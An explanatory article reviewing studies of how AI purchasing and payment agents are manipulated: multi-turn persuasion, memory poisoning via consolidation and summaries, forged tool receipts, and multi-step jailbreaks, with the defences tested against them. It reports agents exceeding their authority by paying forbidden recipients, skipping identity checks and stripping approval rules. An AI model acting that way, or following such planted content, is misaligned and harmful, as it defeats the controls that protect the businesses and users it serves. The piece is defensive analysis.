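| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 |
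| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 / 25.6 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 |

Claude's results are the most relevant to a procurement agent. After a debate, Claude changed its stated position in about a quarter of cases but changed its actions in 40% of cases. Someone who checks an agent only by asking for its limit could miss such a change, so the believed limit has to include what the agent approves. GPT-5 changed its stated position more often than its actions.

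Geng and colleagues also varied the number of rounds from two to ten for GPT-5 and Claude. Stated beliefs changed early and then levelled off, while changes in behaviour grew substantially as the conversation went on. This is the best support here for the idea that a longer conversation can achieve something a short one can't. The researchers found no significant difference in behaviour between persuasion techniques, which included appeals to facts, values, social norms, empathy and the views of respected people.

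To find out which sentences caused the shifts in the reading tasks, the researchers blanked out those closest in meaning to the survey questions. This did not consistently reduce or increase the shifts. With conservative texts, Grok 4 shifted in 90% of cases whether it read the full version or one without the 200 most relevant sentences. The researchers concluded that a text's broader framing mattered more than its specific statements. If purchasing conversations work the same way, a filter that removes every mention of the limit might leave much of the influence in place, though the study did not test this.

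These figures don't measure how often an attack succeeds. A model that reconsiders a moral dilemma after hearing a good argument may be doing what its developers want, because the dilemma has no official answer. A spending limit does, and it may be in the system prompt throughout the conversation. Some of GPT-5's changes were also probably towards more caution. Claude often refused the safety requests, and Geng and colleagues report that this made it more likely to persuade its partner that a request was harmful.

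The researchers measured each change immediately afterwards, so they could not tell how long it lasted. They tested models from 2025, most of which developers have since replaced. The results give good reason to expect that long conversations can change a model's positions, but they show very little about how often such conversations would change a current agent's view of its spending limit.

### Counting one source ten times

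A simple calculation shows how repetition could change an agent's view when no single message is convincing. Suppose the agent starts with a probability of 0.1% that the company has raised its limit, which is the same as odds of 1 to 999. Under Bayes' rule, each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence would be if the limit had gone up than if it had not. Suppose that a supplier's statement about the higher limit gets a ratio of 2, so that it doubles the odds. After *n* statements, each counted as independent evidence, the odds are:

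odds = (1 / 999) × 2ⁿ

Ten statements multiply the odds by 1,024, which raises the probability to about 51%. Most of the increase comes late. The probability is still only 3% after five statements, so a check at that point would find little wrong, but it reaches 89% after thirteen.

The mistake is to count the statements as independent. If all ten come from one supplier repeating itself, the last nine add no information, so the odds double only once and the probability is about 0.2%. Even if each repetition raised the odds by another 10%, the probability after ten statements would be under 0.5%.

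A ratio of 2 is too high even for the first statement. A supplier who would profit from a higher limit has a reason to claim that it exists whether or not it does, so the claim should barely change the odds. The agent's own summaries can make the error worse, because each time one repeats the supplier's claim, the agent later reads another statement in favour of the higher limit that comes from no new source.

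The calculation models an error in reasoning and does not measure any system. The starting probability and the doubling are only illustrative, and a language model may not hold anything like these odds. Even a correctly calculated probability would not be enough to justify a larger order. A human buyer who was 99% sure that her limit had gone up would still have to ask the officer who sets it before signing one.

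*A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, a small 2026 experiment by Liu, Zheng and colleagues, examined a related problem, in which a conversational system builds up unsupported premises from one turn to the next. The researchers ran 12-turn conversations with nine synthetic users, each under three conditions: no intervention, a single safety framing, and periodic grounding, in which they repeatedly intervened to counter unsupported claims. Two newer models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2, scored how far each system had endorsed such claims, on a scale from −1 to 4.

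Periodic grounding lowered the average score by 0.55 points compared with no intervention (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.73). Liu and colleagues found no detectable difference between periodic grounding and the single framing, but with only nine users they could easily have missed one. The judges may also have recognised the versions by their style, since a simple test could identify them from the replies more often than chance. A similar measure for a procurement agent would be to show the model the official limit again before each decision. The pilot involved no purchases, so it did not test whether this would stop a supplier's version of the limit from replacing the official one.

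## How a false limit enters and persists in agent memory

An agent normally begins each new session with its system prompt, which still gives the official limit. An attacker who has talked the agent into a higher figure then has to start again, unless something from the conversation has reached the agent's persistent memory. MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, describes how an attacker can influence a model through earlier messages in the same thread or get it to add instructions or preferences to its memory. The reported three-week attack would have needed a change to memory, unless the manufacturer kept a single thread open the whole time.

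### From one remark to a general rule

Suppose the procurement agent with the $10,000 limit buys pump parts from a regular supplier. In an email about delivery dates, the supplier's representative mentions that the agent's company let a $14,000 order through in March without the usual sign-off, because a flood had stopped production. This may be true, but it concerns one order, and the supplier has no authority over the limit. The remark has to pass through four stages before it can affect a purchase.

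The agent's software first records the exchange, probably as the whole email with the sender's name and the date, so anyone who opens the record can see that a supplier was describing a past event. The remark goes no further if the software stores only completed orders or keeps suppliers' emails out of memory.

The next step is consolidation, in which a model turns past exchanges into shorter notes or rules. A careful note would record that, according to the supplier, the company made one exception in March for flood repairs. A shorter note might record that urgent orders for pump parts can go up to $14,000 without sign-off. The shorter note no longer identifies the supplier as the source, and it turns one order during a flood into a rule for a whole class of orders. This can happen without anyone lying. Developers want notes that are short and useful later, and a general rule is more useful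 than an anecdote. But the supplier gains nothing if the model leaves out the remark as a detail in an email about deliveries, or keeps the flood and the date in its note.

The note then has to come up again at the right moment. When a request arrives, the software usually compares it with the stored notes by representing each text as a list of numbers. Only the few notes whose lists are closest to the request's enter the context. A note about urgent pump parts could come up for a pump order in June but probably not for an order of laptops, and it competes with every other note about pumps. *Trust No History*, Kaharova and Komenda's slides for a 2026 OWASP conference, points out that the search returns the closest text, which need not be true.

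Finally, the agent has to use the note to justify an action. Given a $13,000 pump order, it might follow the system prompt, ask a person, or treat the note as an exception the company has already agreed to. Even in the last case, an enforced limit would stop the order.

The supplier succeeds only if all four stages go its way. If each had an 80% chance of doing so, the remark would lead to an approval only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). But a supplier may write every week, and a single stored rule can affect many orders.

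Kaharova and Komenda use an invented bank agent to illustrate how information is lost at consolidation. A model reduces a 90-minute conversation to a 200-token summary. In the conversation, someone says once that compliance staff must sign off anything above $50,000, while the idea that important clients get faster approval comes up repeatedly. The summary includes the faster approval and omits the sign-off. In another of their examples, three agents pass on a false claim from a wiki page. The second agent cites the first agent's policy review as its source, and the third cites the agreement between the other two, so neither cites the wiki page. The slides include no data on how often either problem occurs.

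### Rules lost without an attacker

Researchers have measured a similar loss in agents that nobody was attacking. A model can read only so much text at once, so when a long task approaches that maximum, the agent's software usually replaces the earlier conversation with a summary, a process called compaction.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) tracked three rules through repeated compactions. On average, about one was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. Task scores were a poor indicator of this loss. For the models with the largest contexts, scores barely changed when the researchers forced compaction at different points. In real coding sessions, the summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone far more often than descriptions of what to build.

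An authorisation limit resembles the text that disappeared. It doesn't help the agent choose a pump or find a delivery date, so a summary of progress on the order can seem complete without it. A company that judged its agent by completed orders might still see good results after the limit was lost.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) studies side constraints, its term for conditions a user sets on how a task should proceed that still apply in later turns. In its worked example, an agent is handling a user's email when compaction drops the user's constraint and restates the task as deleting promotional and spam messages. The agent could then carry out the summarised task perfectly and still do something the user had ruled out.

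Instruction drift leaves the constraint in the context, whereas *Governance Decay* (2026) attributes the loss it studied to compaction deleting it. After that, a better model cannot help by paying closer attention, because the constraint is no longer in its context.

A limit in the system prompt should be safer, since the software normally supplies that prompt again with each request. Restrictions added partway through a task, such as a manager's instruction to buy nothing else from a supplier until an audit is over, are easier to lose. In the pump example, the summary might keep the supplier's story about March but omit a manager's reply that the company would not repeat the exception. An approval above the limit is therefore weak evidence of an attack by itself. Investigators would need the original exchange to tell whether somebody planted the rule or the summary left out the restriction.

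### The Backchain Memory Attack

Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *BMA*, tested whether an outsider could deliberately exploit consolidation. Their Backchain Memory Attack changes one passage in low-trust text, such as a report from someone outside the organisation, and relies on the agent's own memory software to turn the edited text into guidance the agent later follows. In one test case, the edited report described a single cancellation. The agent's memory software turned it into a general procedure that began with the reservation code. When a later customer asked to cancel, the agent retrieved the procedure and cancelled the booking before checking the customer's identity. The report's writer was entitled to describe what had happened but not to relax the identity check.

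The attack uses a language model to plan backwards from the action the attacker wants. The model identifies a memory that would prompt that action, then searches for an edit that might cause the agent to write such a memory. The edit had to be a statement of at most 96 tokens, in text the attacker already controlled. The attacker could not write to the memory, change the later task or see the results.

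The researchers let the attacker practise on a separate set of scenarios, running the attack up to eight times against a copy of the agent that they could reset. After each failure, they told it whether the memory had failed to form, to be retrieved, or to change the agent's action. For the real test, the attacker drafted up to 16 edits, ranked them by their predicted success at the weakest of these three steps, and submitted one. An ordinary supplier would not have this access to a customer's agent, but one who could rent the same commercial product might build a rough copy.

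Fan and colleagues used 240 test scenarios drawn from customer service, tool use, online shopping and tasks that ran over several sessions. Each scenario had ten later tasks, and three models attempted every task, giving 7,200 cases. The attack achieved certified success in 18.8% of cases, compared with 13.4% for the strongest comparison method with the same access, a difference of 5.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 8.8).

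#### What "certified" excludes

An agent may take the action an attacker wants for reasons unrelated to its memory. To rule these out, the researchers wrote down before the attack which memory ought to form. They checked that it did form and that it entered the context of the later task. They then repeated the task under five other conditions:

- with the outsider's original text restored;
- with the resulting memory hidden from the agent;
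- with that memory and everything derived from it deleted;
- with the edited episode in its raw form, without the generated memory;
- with a plain factual record that kept the source and the original circumstances.

A case counted only if the unwanted action disappeared under all five. The 18.8% therefore excludes agents that would have acted the same way without the edit, copied the episode directly, or needed only the facts. It also excludes cases where the edit produced a harmful memory other than the one the researchers had registered.

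Without these tests the ranking reverses, with the comparison method producing the target action in 36.5% of cases and the Backchain attack in 31.2%. Only 36.7% of the comparison method's successes passed certification, against 60.3% of the Backchain attack's. Certification is a good way to establish that memory caused the action, but a company would lose the same money on an uncertified bad order, so the success rates before certification matter for estimating overall risk.

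The condition with the factual record is especially relevant to the pump supplier. In 21.5% of cases, a memory derived from the edit caused a critical action that the memory's source had no right to authorise. Replacing the generated memory with a factual record that kept the source and scope but contained no procedure for future cases eliminated 19.4 of those 21.5 percentage points, so most of these actions resulted from turning a report into a rule.

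This is hard to prevent by asking the memory software to summarise more carefully. When the researchers reused their edits unchanged on four other consolidation policies, certified success was 14.5% with a policy designed to preserve scope and 12.8% with one designed to preserve whole episodes. An attacker who had prepared for those policies might have done better.

The memory writer in the main test was also a small model, Qwen3.5-4B. With a 27-billion-parameter model, the reused edits succeeded in 11.4% of cases, and their lead over the comparison method shrank to 1.8 percentage points. A company with a stronger memory writer might see fewer false rules, but the experiment doesn't show how many fewer if the attacker had practised against that writer.

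#### What the defences stopped

Fan and colleagues then tried the same edits against three defences. The first checked each update to the memory. The second showed the model each memory's source, or provenance. The third, provenance-bound authorisation, recorded the source of every memory and used that record to decide whether an action could go ahead.

| Defence | Target action occurred | Certified success | Legitimate actions completed |
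|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 18.8% | 95.9% |
| Checking memory updates | 25.0% | 13.7% | 86.4% |
| Showing provenance to the model | 21.6% | 11.0% | 90.9% |
| Provenance-bound authorisation | 5.1% | 2.0% | 92.1% |

The better of the two memory-side controls still left 11.0%. Under that control, the model could see that a memory came from an untrusted source, but it still decided what to do about it. Provenance-bound authorisation takes this decision away from the model by blocking a critical action unless a trusted person's approval or a standing policy covers that particular action, including the tool, the time and the details of the request. The pump note could remain in memory and help the agent predict demand, but it could not authorise a $13,000 order.

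This defence also blocked some legitimate work, but less than the other two did. It requires software that carries each statement's source through every later summary, and someone has to list the critical actions in advance. When the researchers adapted the attack to this defence, the attack's certified success rose from 2.0% to 3.7%.

Even the 2.0% rate is for a single edit. If ten attempts were independent, at least one would succeed about 18% of the time at that rate, and about 88% of the time at the undefended rate of 18.8%. Both figures are probably too high, because an agent that ignores a claim once is likely to ignore it again. The scenarios also did not test changes to spending limits, for which the percentages may be quite different. Still, a single attempt was sometimes enough, as in the Freysa game.

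### Other ways into an agent's memory

An employee who uses a procurement agent has more control over its memory than a supplier does. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates MINJA, an attack on agents that store past requests with their reasoning and later retrieve similar ones as worked examples. The attacker, an ordinary user, makes a normal request about one item and adds an explanation that redirects the agent to another. The agent follows the explanation and stores its own reasoning.

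The user then makes similar requests, giving less of the explanation each time. The agent keeps making the false connection because it now has its own earlier reasoning as an example. Eventually the memory contains ordinary-looking requests whose answers include the false connection, and another user who asks about the first item gets a response about the second. As in a slow-drift attack, each step depends on what the agent accepted before.

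On average, 98.2% of the attacker's requests produced the false reasoning, and that reasoning reappeared in 76.8% of the answers to later requests about the chosen item. Against one agent, which shopped online, the attack redirected requests for one product to another in 77.4% of tests with GPT-4 and 98.9% with GPT-4o. Both models are old, so newer ones may behave differently.

MINJA also depends on all users sharing a memory. A company can avoid that, but Dong and colleagues note that an attacker could take over another user's account. The agents started with empty or nearly empty memories. When the researchers raised the number of harmless requests from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate on one set of medical records fell from 68.9% to 31.1%. The rate hardly changed for the shopping agent, so a company shouldn't assume that a busy purchasing department would weaken the attack.

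Unit 42 demonstrated a different weakness in a travel chatbot that ran on Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service that has a model summarise the user's goals and the assistant's actions at the end of each session. A malicious web page contained forged markers that made part of its text appear to lie outside the conversation, where the summarising model's instructions would normally be. The model included the attacker's instructions in the summary under an invented topic. The user saw nothing odd, because the attack changed the summary but not the chatbot's replies. Several days later the user returned to book a trip, and the chatbot sent the booking details to the attacker's server.

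The service puts stored summaries among the system instructions of each new session. A supplier's claim about a spending limit could therefore return among the operator's own instructions after being summarised once. Developers can set the service to keep these summaries for up to 365 days.

Unit 42 gives no success rate and ran the demonstration with Amazon's guardrails switched off. Amazon replied that its filter for prompt attacks is effective, and Unit 42 accepts that the built-in protections can stop this particular attack. The filter would catch forged markers more easily than the pump supplier's remark, which contains no instruction. Kaharova and Komenda make a similar point about audits of stored memory. An auditor searching for commands would catch a note that switches off dual approval, but might miss one that describes a vendor as a long-trusted partner with authorisation on file.

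Cisco's researchers found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, could also give its memory too much authority. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* describes how the agent offered to install missing software packages for a project, which is normally helpful, and malicious content reached its memory. Because the system prompt included user memories, that content could influence the agent's behaviour in other projects and after restarts. Anthropic then removed user memories from the system prompt, which closed the path Cisco had found.

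The article's author co-leads ASI06, Memory and Context Poisoning, a category in the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that OWASP (2025) published in December 2025. The author explains that persistence defines the category. ASI06 concerns content that an agent carries forward and continues to trust, rather than a malicious message that may lead to one bad answer. *OWASP ASI06*, by the security vendor PointGuard AI, summarises the common patterns, including poisoned entries in the stores that agents search and crafted content that a model summarises into memory, as happened to the travel chatbot.

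PointGuard AI also lists long-term memory drift, where repeated small changes shift what the agent has stored. A series of clarifications about a spending limit would closely fit this description. More than 100 experts contributed to OWASP's list, so the category is good evidence that specialists take the risk seriously, but it doesn't show how often such drift occurs.

Much better evidence shows that ordinary businesses try to write to other people's AI memories. Microsoft's security researchers examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts from 31 real companies, one of which sold security products. The companies had put the prompts behind buttons that offered to summarise a page with AI. Clicking one opened the user's own assistant with a prefilled request, which included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted or authoritative source.

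Microsoft reports that the effect of these attempts varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. The companies wanted assistants to recommend them and did not try to change spending limits. But a company that plants a note to become a preferred source has much the same motive as a supplier who wants larger orders, and suppliers write to procurement agents every day.

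### When the agent acts on a false memory

A planted note still has to outweigh everything else the agent reads, and results vary between experiments on how often it does. In *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (2025), Princeton researchers studied ElizaOS, a framework for agents that handle cryptocurrency. They showed that ElizaOS stores successful transactions and reads them back into the agent's context, where false entries can make an attacker's request look like normal practice. A memory planted on Discord, a chat service, could affect a different user on X. Some of the attacks assume the attacker can edit the memory database directly, which a supplier normally could not do.

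The researchers then tested four models on more than 150 tasks, with over 500 attack cases. *When Your AI Assistant Gets Gaslit*, d'Oleire Uquillas's article for Princeton's AI Lab, reports that even the strongest models followed the false memories more than half the time. Asking the user to confirm each transaction did little to help, because the agent filled in the attacker's address by default when it asked for permission. Additional security training reduced the attacks' success rate to about 2% on simpler tasks.

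Students at Stanford obtained a much lower figure in 2026 with a personal finance assistant. They trained an attacking model to plant false memories about details such as the user's rent or pay, while leaving the true memories in place. In 96.5% of 600 trials, the false memory was among the five that the assistant retrieved, but the assistant gave the false value in only 8.8% of trials. This rate was 10.7% without account records and 6.8% with them, even though the records never stated the answer outright.

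In a smaller test with hand-written false memories, the assistant used the false value in 5 of 18 answers when consulting its tools was optional, and in 1 of 18 when it was required. The samples are too small to give a reliable rate, and the assistant ran on a small, older model. The models, tasks and attacks also differ too much to compare the results directly with Princeton's. Together, the student tests still suggest that an agent is less likely to act on a false memory when it has the true value or related records to compare it with.

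For a procurement agent, this should help most against a note that gives the wrong limit. An agent that finds $15,000 in its memory and $10,000 in the official policy can see the conflict. The pump note is harder to catch because it gives the correct limit of $10,000 and adds an exception for urgent parts. Looking up the official limit would not expose the note unless the policy also ruled out exceptions not listed there.

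## How often agents with payment tools give way, and whether many turns help

The memory experiments mostly used small or older models, and few of them involved payments. The largest test of current models with a payment tool was based on a public contest that APort Technologies, a Toronto company, ran in 2026. Contestants tried to talk an AI agent at a simulated bank into sending money to recipients its policy did not allow. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) replayed the contestants' messages against 14 models from eight companies, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

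At the three policy levels that allow a fair comparison, the models paid a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 evaluations, or about 0.18%. When an authorisation check compared each payment with the written policy first, this happened in none of 69,297 evaluations. Uchibeke founded APort, which develops the check, and designed, ran and analysed the test.

### The contest and the replay

The contest had a prize pool of $6,500 and produced 4,371 usable attacks, nearly all in one week in March. They came from 1,128 sessions, each an independent attempt by one participant. Uchibeke replayed each attack as the contestant's final message alone and as the contestant's whole sequence of messages, both with and without the check. The model, prompt and payment tool stayed the same.

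Each attack stayed at the policy level where the contestant first tried it. The last column gives the share of evaluations in which the model, without the check, called the payment tool to send money to any recipient.

| Level | Largest payment | Permitted recipients | Payment requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50,000 | Anyone | 10.9% |
| 2 | $2,500 | Three | 3.0% |
| 3 | $500 | One | 0.1% |
| 4 | $1,000 | One, with an audit code | 79.4% |
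| 5 | No payments allowed | None | 25.3% |

Levels 1 and 5 provide little evidence about persuasion, so the main results come from Levels 2 to 4. Level 1 permits any recipient, and the Level 5 prompt instructs the model to call the payment tool because a guard will intercept the call.

The prompt at Level 4 tells the agent to process documented transfers to one approved recipient, and nearly all the payments behind the 79.4% figure went to that recipient. Across Levels 2 to 4, 99.4% of the payment requests named a permitted recipient. Counting every request as a successful attack would give a failure rate of 37%, about 200 times the rate of payments to forbidden recipients.

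Some models have no complete results for whole sequences behind the check, so the two totals cover slightly different tests. Uchibeke also compared 68,970 cases in which the same model received the same attack in the same form under both conditions. The models made 105 forbidden payments without the check and none with it. The check still allowed other payments, and 25,370 evaluations behind it included one. It refused 187 of the 25,640 payment calls it examined, 148 of them because of the recipient.

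### What the 0.38% bound means

A test with no failures can't show that the failure rate is zero. Suppose that a fraction *p* of all sessions would lead to a forbidden payment despite the check. The probability of seeing none in *n* independent sessions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The attacks at Levels 2 to 4 came from 790 sessions, so the upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

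(1 − *p*)⁷⁹⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 / 790 ≈ 0.38%

With 95% confidence, fewer than about one session in 263 (0.38%) would get a forbidden payment past the check. Treating all 69,297 evaluations as independent would reduce this upper bound to 0.0043%. Uchibeke prefers the higher figure because one person's attacks tend to resemble each other, and each attack ran on several models.

The bound assumes that future attackers resemble the contestants. It also measures only how reliably the software applied the policy's list of permitted recipients, not how well the agent resisted persuasion. The check and the scoring both used that list, and the check did not use the conversation, so a forbidden payment could get through only if the software failed to apply the list. The zero is good evidence that the software worked, but the bound does not cover cases where a company puts the wrong supplier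 on the list or leaves another route to the payment tool.

### Forged receipts

One technique accounts for most of the 140 forbidden payments. In 103 attempts from eight sessions, all at Level 2, contestants wrote text that imitated the output of a tool for verifying recipients, which made it look as though the agent had already checked and approved the recipient.

When Uchibeke replayed the whole sequences, these attempts led to a forbidden payment in 111 of 1,441 evaluations, or 7.7%. Only two other forbidden payments occurred in whole-sequence replays at Level 2. Seven of the 14 models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Kimi K3, made at least one forbidden payment in response to these attempts.

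Across Levels 2 to 4, claims of authority were far more common than forged receipts but succeeded about a hundredth as often, in 13 of 17,666 whole-sequence evaluations (0.07%). Emotional appeals failed in all 1,134 evaluations.

A forged receipt in an agent's context can pass for a record of the agent's own work. The model can then pay the wrong recipient while still applying its rule to pay only verified ones, because it wrongly treats that recipient as verified. For a procurement agent, the equivalent would be a false record that a manager had approved an order or that the finance system had returned a higher limit.

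The final messages alone were much less effective, producing one forbidden payment in 532 evaluations. The two replays differed in content as well as length, so the longer conversation may not explain the gap. The 532 evaluations equal exactly 38 messages on 14 models, which suggests that in the other 65 attempts the receipt was only in an earlier message. Even a final message that contains a receipt may make little sense without the request it refers to. The replay does not test whether one message with all the same content would have worked equally well.

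Without the forged receipts, the whole sequences led to 19 forbidden payments in 36,077 evaluations (about 0.05%) and the final messages led to nine in 38,792 (about 0.02%), so the whole sequences may still have a small advantage. But only 24 of the 790 sessions produced any of the 140 payments, and one session produced 67 of them, so a single contestant's good idea could account for a difference of this size.

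These results count against the claim that an attacker can succeed through patience alone. If that were true, claims of authority and emotional appeals should have worked much more often over a whole conversation, but they almost always failed. The Backchain Memory Attack also succeeded with one edit and no gradual pressure. Time could still help an attacker learn what a genuine approval record looks like, but the attack would then depend mainly on the record.

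However, the replays probably understate what a patient person could do. The contestants wrote their later messages in response to the live agent, but Uchibeke sent the same messages to every model regardless of its replies. A real attacker would change course after a refusal. Attacks also transferred poorly between models. Of 2,809 attacks at Levels 2 to 4, 73 defeated at least one model when replayed in full, and none defeated more than five models.

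### Approved suppliers and larger amounts

The contest barely tested the persuasion needed for a slow-drift attack on a spending limit. Contestants won by getting money to a forbidden recipient, so they had little reason to push for a larger amount. The check refused only 13 calls for breaching a limit.

The main measure also does not account for the amount paid. Suppose a regular supplier is one of the three permitted recipients at Level 2 and persuades the agent to pay $2,600, which is $100 over the limit. The authorisation check should block that payment. Without the check, the payment could go through, and it would not count among the 140 failures because the recipient is on the list. Existing suppliers are in this position, so the 0.18% rate does not estimate how often an agent would exceed its limit.

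The test also didn't include persistent memory or contact lasting weeks. Each evaluation ran only once, and the contestants were volunteers competing for modest prizes. Uchibeke's conflict of interest is a good reason for an independent repetition, but the main count is based on payments the tool carried out, so it doesn't depend on judging what a model meant. Most of the data and the analysis script are public, so others can recompute the main figures.

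### Harmful tasks in small steps

*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger advantage for long conversations. Its automated attacker, STING, uses one model to invent a harmless-looking persona and divide a harmful task into phases. Another model talks to the target agent, and two judges check whether the agent has refused or completed the phase, so that the attacker can rephrase its request or move on.

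The evaluation covered 44 harmful tasks, each in four wordings. The score is the share of a task's requirements that the agent met, such as using the right tools in the right order. The table compares a single direct request with STING and with X-Teaming, an earlier multi-turn attack designed for chatbots.

| Model | One message | STING, up to 5 plans | STING, up to 10 plans | X-Teaming, up to 5 plans |
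|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 35.1 | 67.8 | 72.7 | 27.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.2 | 57.2 | 61.8 | 15.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0 | 28.0 | 32.3 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.3 | 29.7 | 34.1 | 5.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.9 | 47.6 | 50.9 | 13.8 |

EPFL, where several of the researchers work, reports that some agents were twice as likely to complete harmful tasks under STING. The scores for three models do roughly double, but STING could try up to ten plans of up to ten turns each, and the researchers kept the highest score. Even a single-message attack that works 5% of the time would work at least once in ten independent attempts about 40% of the time. Talokar and colleagues did not give the direct request as many attempts, so the table doesn't show how much of the increase came from conversation rather than repeated attempts.

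X-Teaming also used many turns but did worse than one direct message on all five models, so the number of turns evidently matters less than how the attacker uses them.

STING hides the harmful purpose by making each phase look like an ordinary job. A filter for malicious prompts reduced Qwen3-Next's score in English by only 3.8%. In purchasing, this tactic is closer to order splitting than to changing what the agent believes its limit is. Order splitting divides one purchase into several that each stay under the limit, so an agent could know its limit and still approve all the parts.

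### Agents bound by company policy

Customer-service agents are a closer match for a procurement agent because they have explicit rules about what they may do for whom. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) tested agents for an airline and a shop, and counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out a specific forbidden action, such as cancelling a non-refundable ticket.

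Their attacking system, CRAFT, reads the company's policy, plans a false story and decides which true facts to leave out. For example, a customer who wanted to cancel might claim to have bought insurance and avoid mentioning the type of ticket. The researchers ran 20 airline cases four times each, using GPT-4o as both attacker and agent. CRAFT succeeded in 56 of the 80 runs, compared with 34 for a user who made the forbidden request with no particular strategy and 38 for one who kept insisting.

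Insistence therefore added four successes in 80, while planned deception added 22. When the researchers removed the part of CRAFT that planned the deception, its success rate fell from 70.0% to 46.6%. They also noticed that agents which had rejected a false premise often accepted it when the attacker later brought it back more subtly. This is some evidence that persistence helps, although they give no figure for it. Every method used several turns, so the results include no comparison with a single message.

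In the shop, the rule was to authenticate customers before taking sensitive actions, and CRAFT succeeded in 2.5% of runs against GPT-4o and 31.7% against Qwen2.5-70B. Both models date from 2024, but the results suggest that it is harder to manipulate an agent into breaking a rule with one clear step than a rule with exceptions. A $10,000 limit with no exceptions would be a rule of this kind, provided it is clear whether delivery counts towards the limit.

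*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful evidence on the number of turns. Its simulated customers tried to get an online shop's agent to break an explicit rule, for example by sending a refund to a new gift card without prior approval. The customers could not see the policy and adapted to the agent's replies. The six models tested included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

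Averaged over the six models, agents failed 20.5% of the time against a customer with no prescribed strategy. Crescendo starts with a harmless topic and then uses gradual escalation, the core of a slow-drift attack, but it did no better, at 20.3%. The failure rate was 25.2% with a foot-in-the-door attack and 39.3% with a detailed story and tactics to suit it.

When the researchers spread the same requests over more, shorter turns, Mistral-Large-3's failure rate did not rise. Placing an honest, unrelated task first had a much larger effect. Every model did worse, and the average failure rate was 56.3%. In one example, a customer had the agent register someone to collect an order, which was allowed, and then asked it to move a gift-card balance to a new email address, which was not.

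To check whether length explained this, Hashemi Rad and colleagues compared conversations of similar length on Mistral-Large-3 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate was 57.2% with an honest task first and 39.9% when the customer spread the attack over more turns. This is a practical problem because any regular supplier has a history of honest business with its customer. In a separate check on GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash, repeating the full policy just before the attack did not help.

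The researchers conclude that the honest task builds trust. That is plausible, but they also count it as a failure when an agent obeys the rule and then doesn't complete the legitimate alternative that the customer finally accepts, so some of the increase could come from agents losing track of two tasks. The honest task was also in the same conversation. A supplier who returned a week later would benefit from it only if the agent's memory kept some record of it.

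### Unsafe files and harmful text

*Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in simulated offices where a user makes several harmless requests before a risky one. An attack counted as successful if the agent left a file in an unsafe state, and 44.4% of attacks succeeded. In one scenario, the user has the agent read a policy file, explain it and make a legitimate correction, then asks it to remove the file's requirement for human approval. An employee could change a procurement agent's limit in much the same way, without persuading the agent that the limit had ever been different.

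Risky requests succeeded less often in the first turn than in turns three to ten. But the early and late requests came from different scenarios, so the late ones may have been easier to accept. Moving the same request to different points in the same conversation would settle this.

Much of the wider literature concerns jailbreaks, in which an attacker gets a model to produce text that its developers trained it to refuse. Song, Liu and Yang (2026), in *MultiBreak*, found that conversations exposed more weaknesses than single messages with the same harmful aims. But a separate system wrote the single messages, so the quality of the writing may have differed too. *M2S* (2025) is an attempt to convert multi-turn attacks into single messages, which is closer to the right comparison. It also cites earlier work in which people succeeded more than 70% of the time over several turns, while automated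 single messages had single-digit success rates. That gap is partly due to comparing skilled people with programs.

*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and Gong, 2026) explains that such comparisons are hard to interpret because a higher success rate may come from better prompts, better decisions about when to retry or change direction, or simply more attempts. In *Reject, Remember, Retry* (Novikova, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the attacker can also delete failed exchanges from the target's history, which a supplier writing to a company's agent normally could not do.

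Model judges can also introduce errors. Uchibeke had two models read the payment transcripts, and one missed 35.6% of the forbidden payments that the tool's records confirmed.

### How far the results conflict

| Study | What counts as success | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uchibeke | Money sent to a forbidden recipient | Final message or whole sequence | 10 of 39,324 or 130 of 37,518 |
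| Talokar and colleagues | Share of a harmful task completed | One message or the best of up to ten plans | 16.0 or 32.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Nakash and colleagues | A specific forbidden action | Asking without a strategy or insisting | 42.5% or 47.5% |
| Hashemi Rad and colleagues | A forbidden action or a missed safe outcome | Attack over more turns or honest task first | 39.9% or 57.2% |
| Bisconti and colleagues | A file in an unsafe state | Risky request in turn 1 or turns 3 to 10 | Lower in turn 1, with different requests |
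| *MultiBreak* | Harmful text | Single message or conversation | Higher in conversation |

The results conflict less than their headline figures suggest. A model fails a jailbreak test as soon as it writes something harmful, but a payment agent can be wrong about many things and still pay a permitted recipient. Most of the other studies also used attackers that could adapt, while Uchibeke replayed fixed attacks. Either difference could explain much of the gap between 0.18% and rates above 40%.

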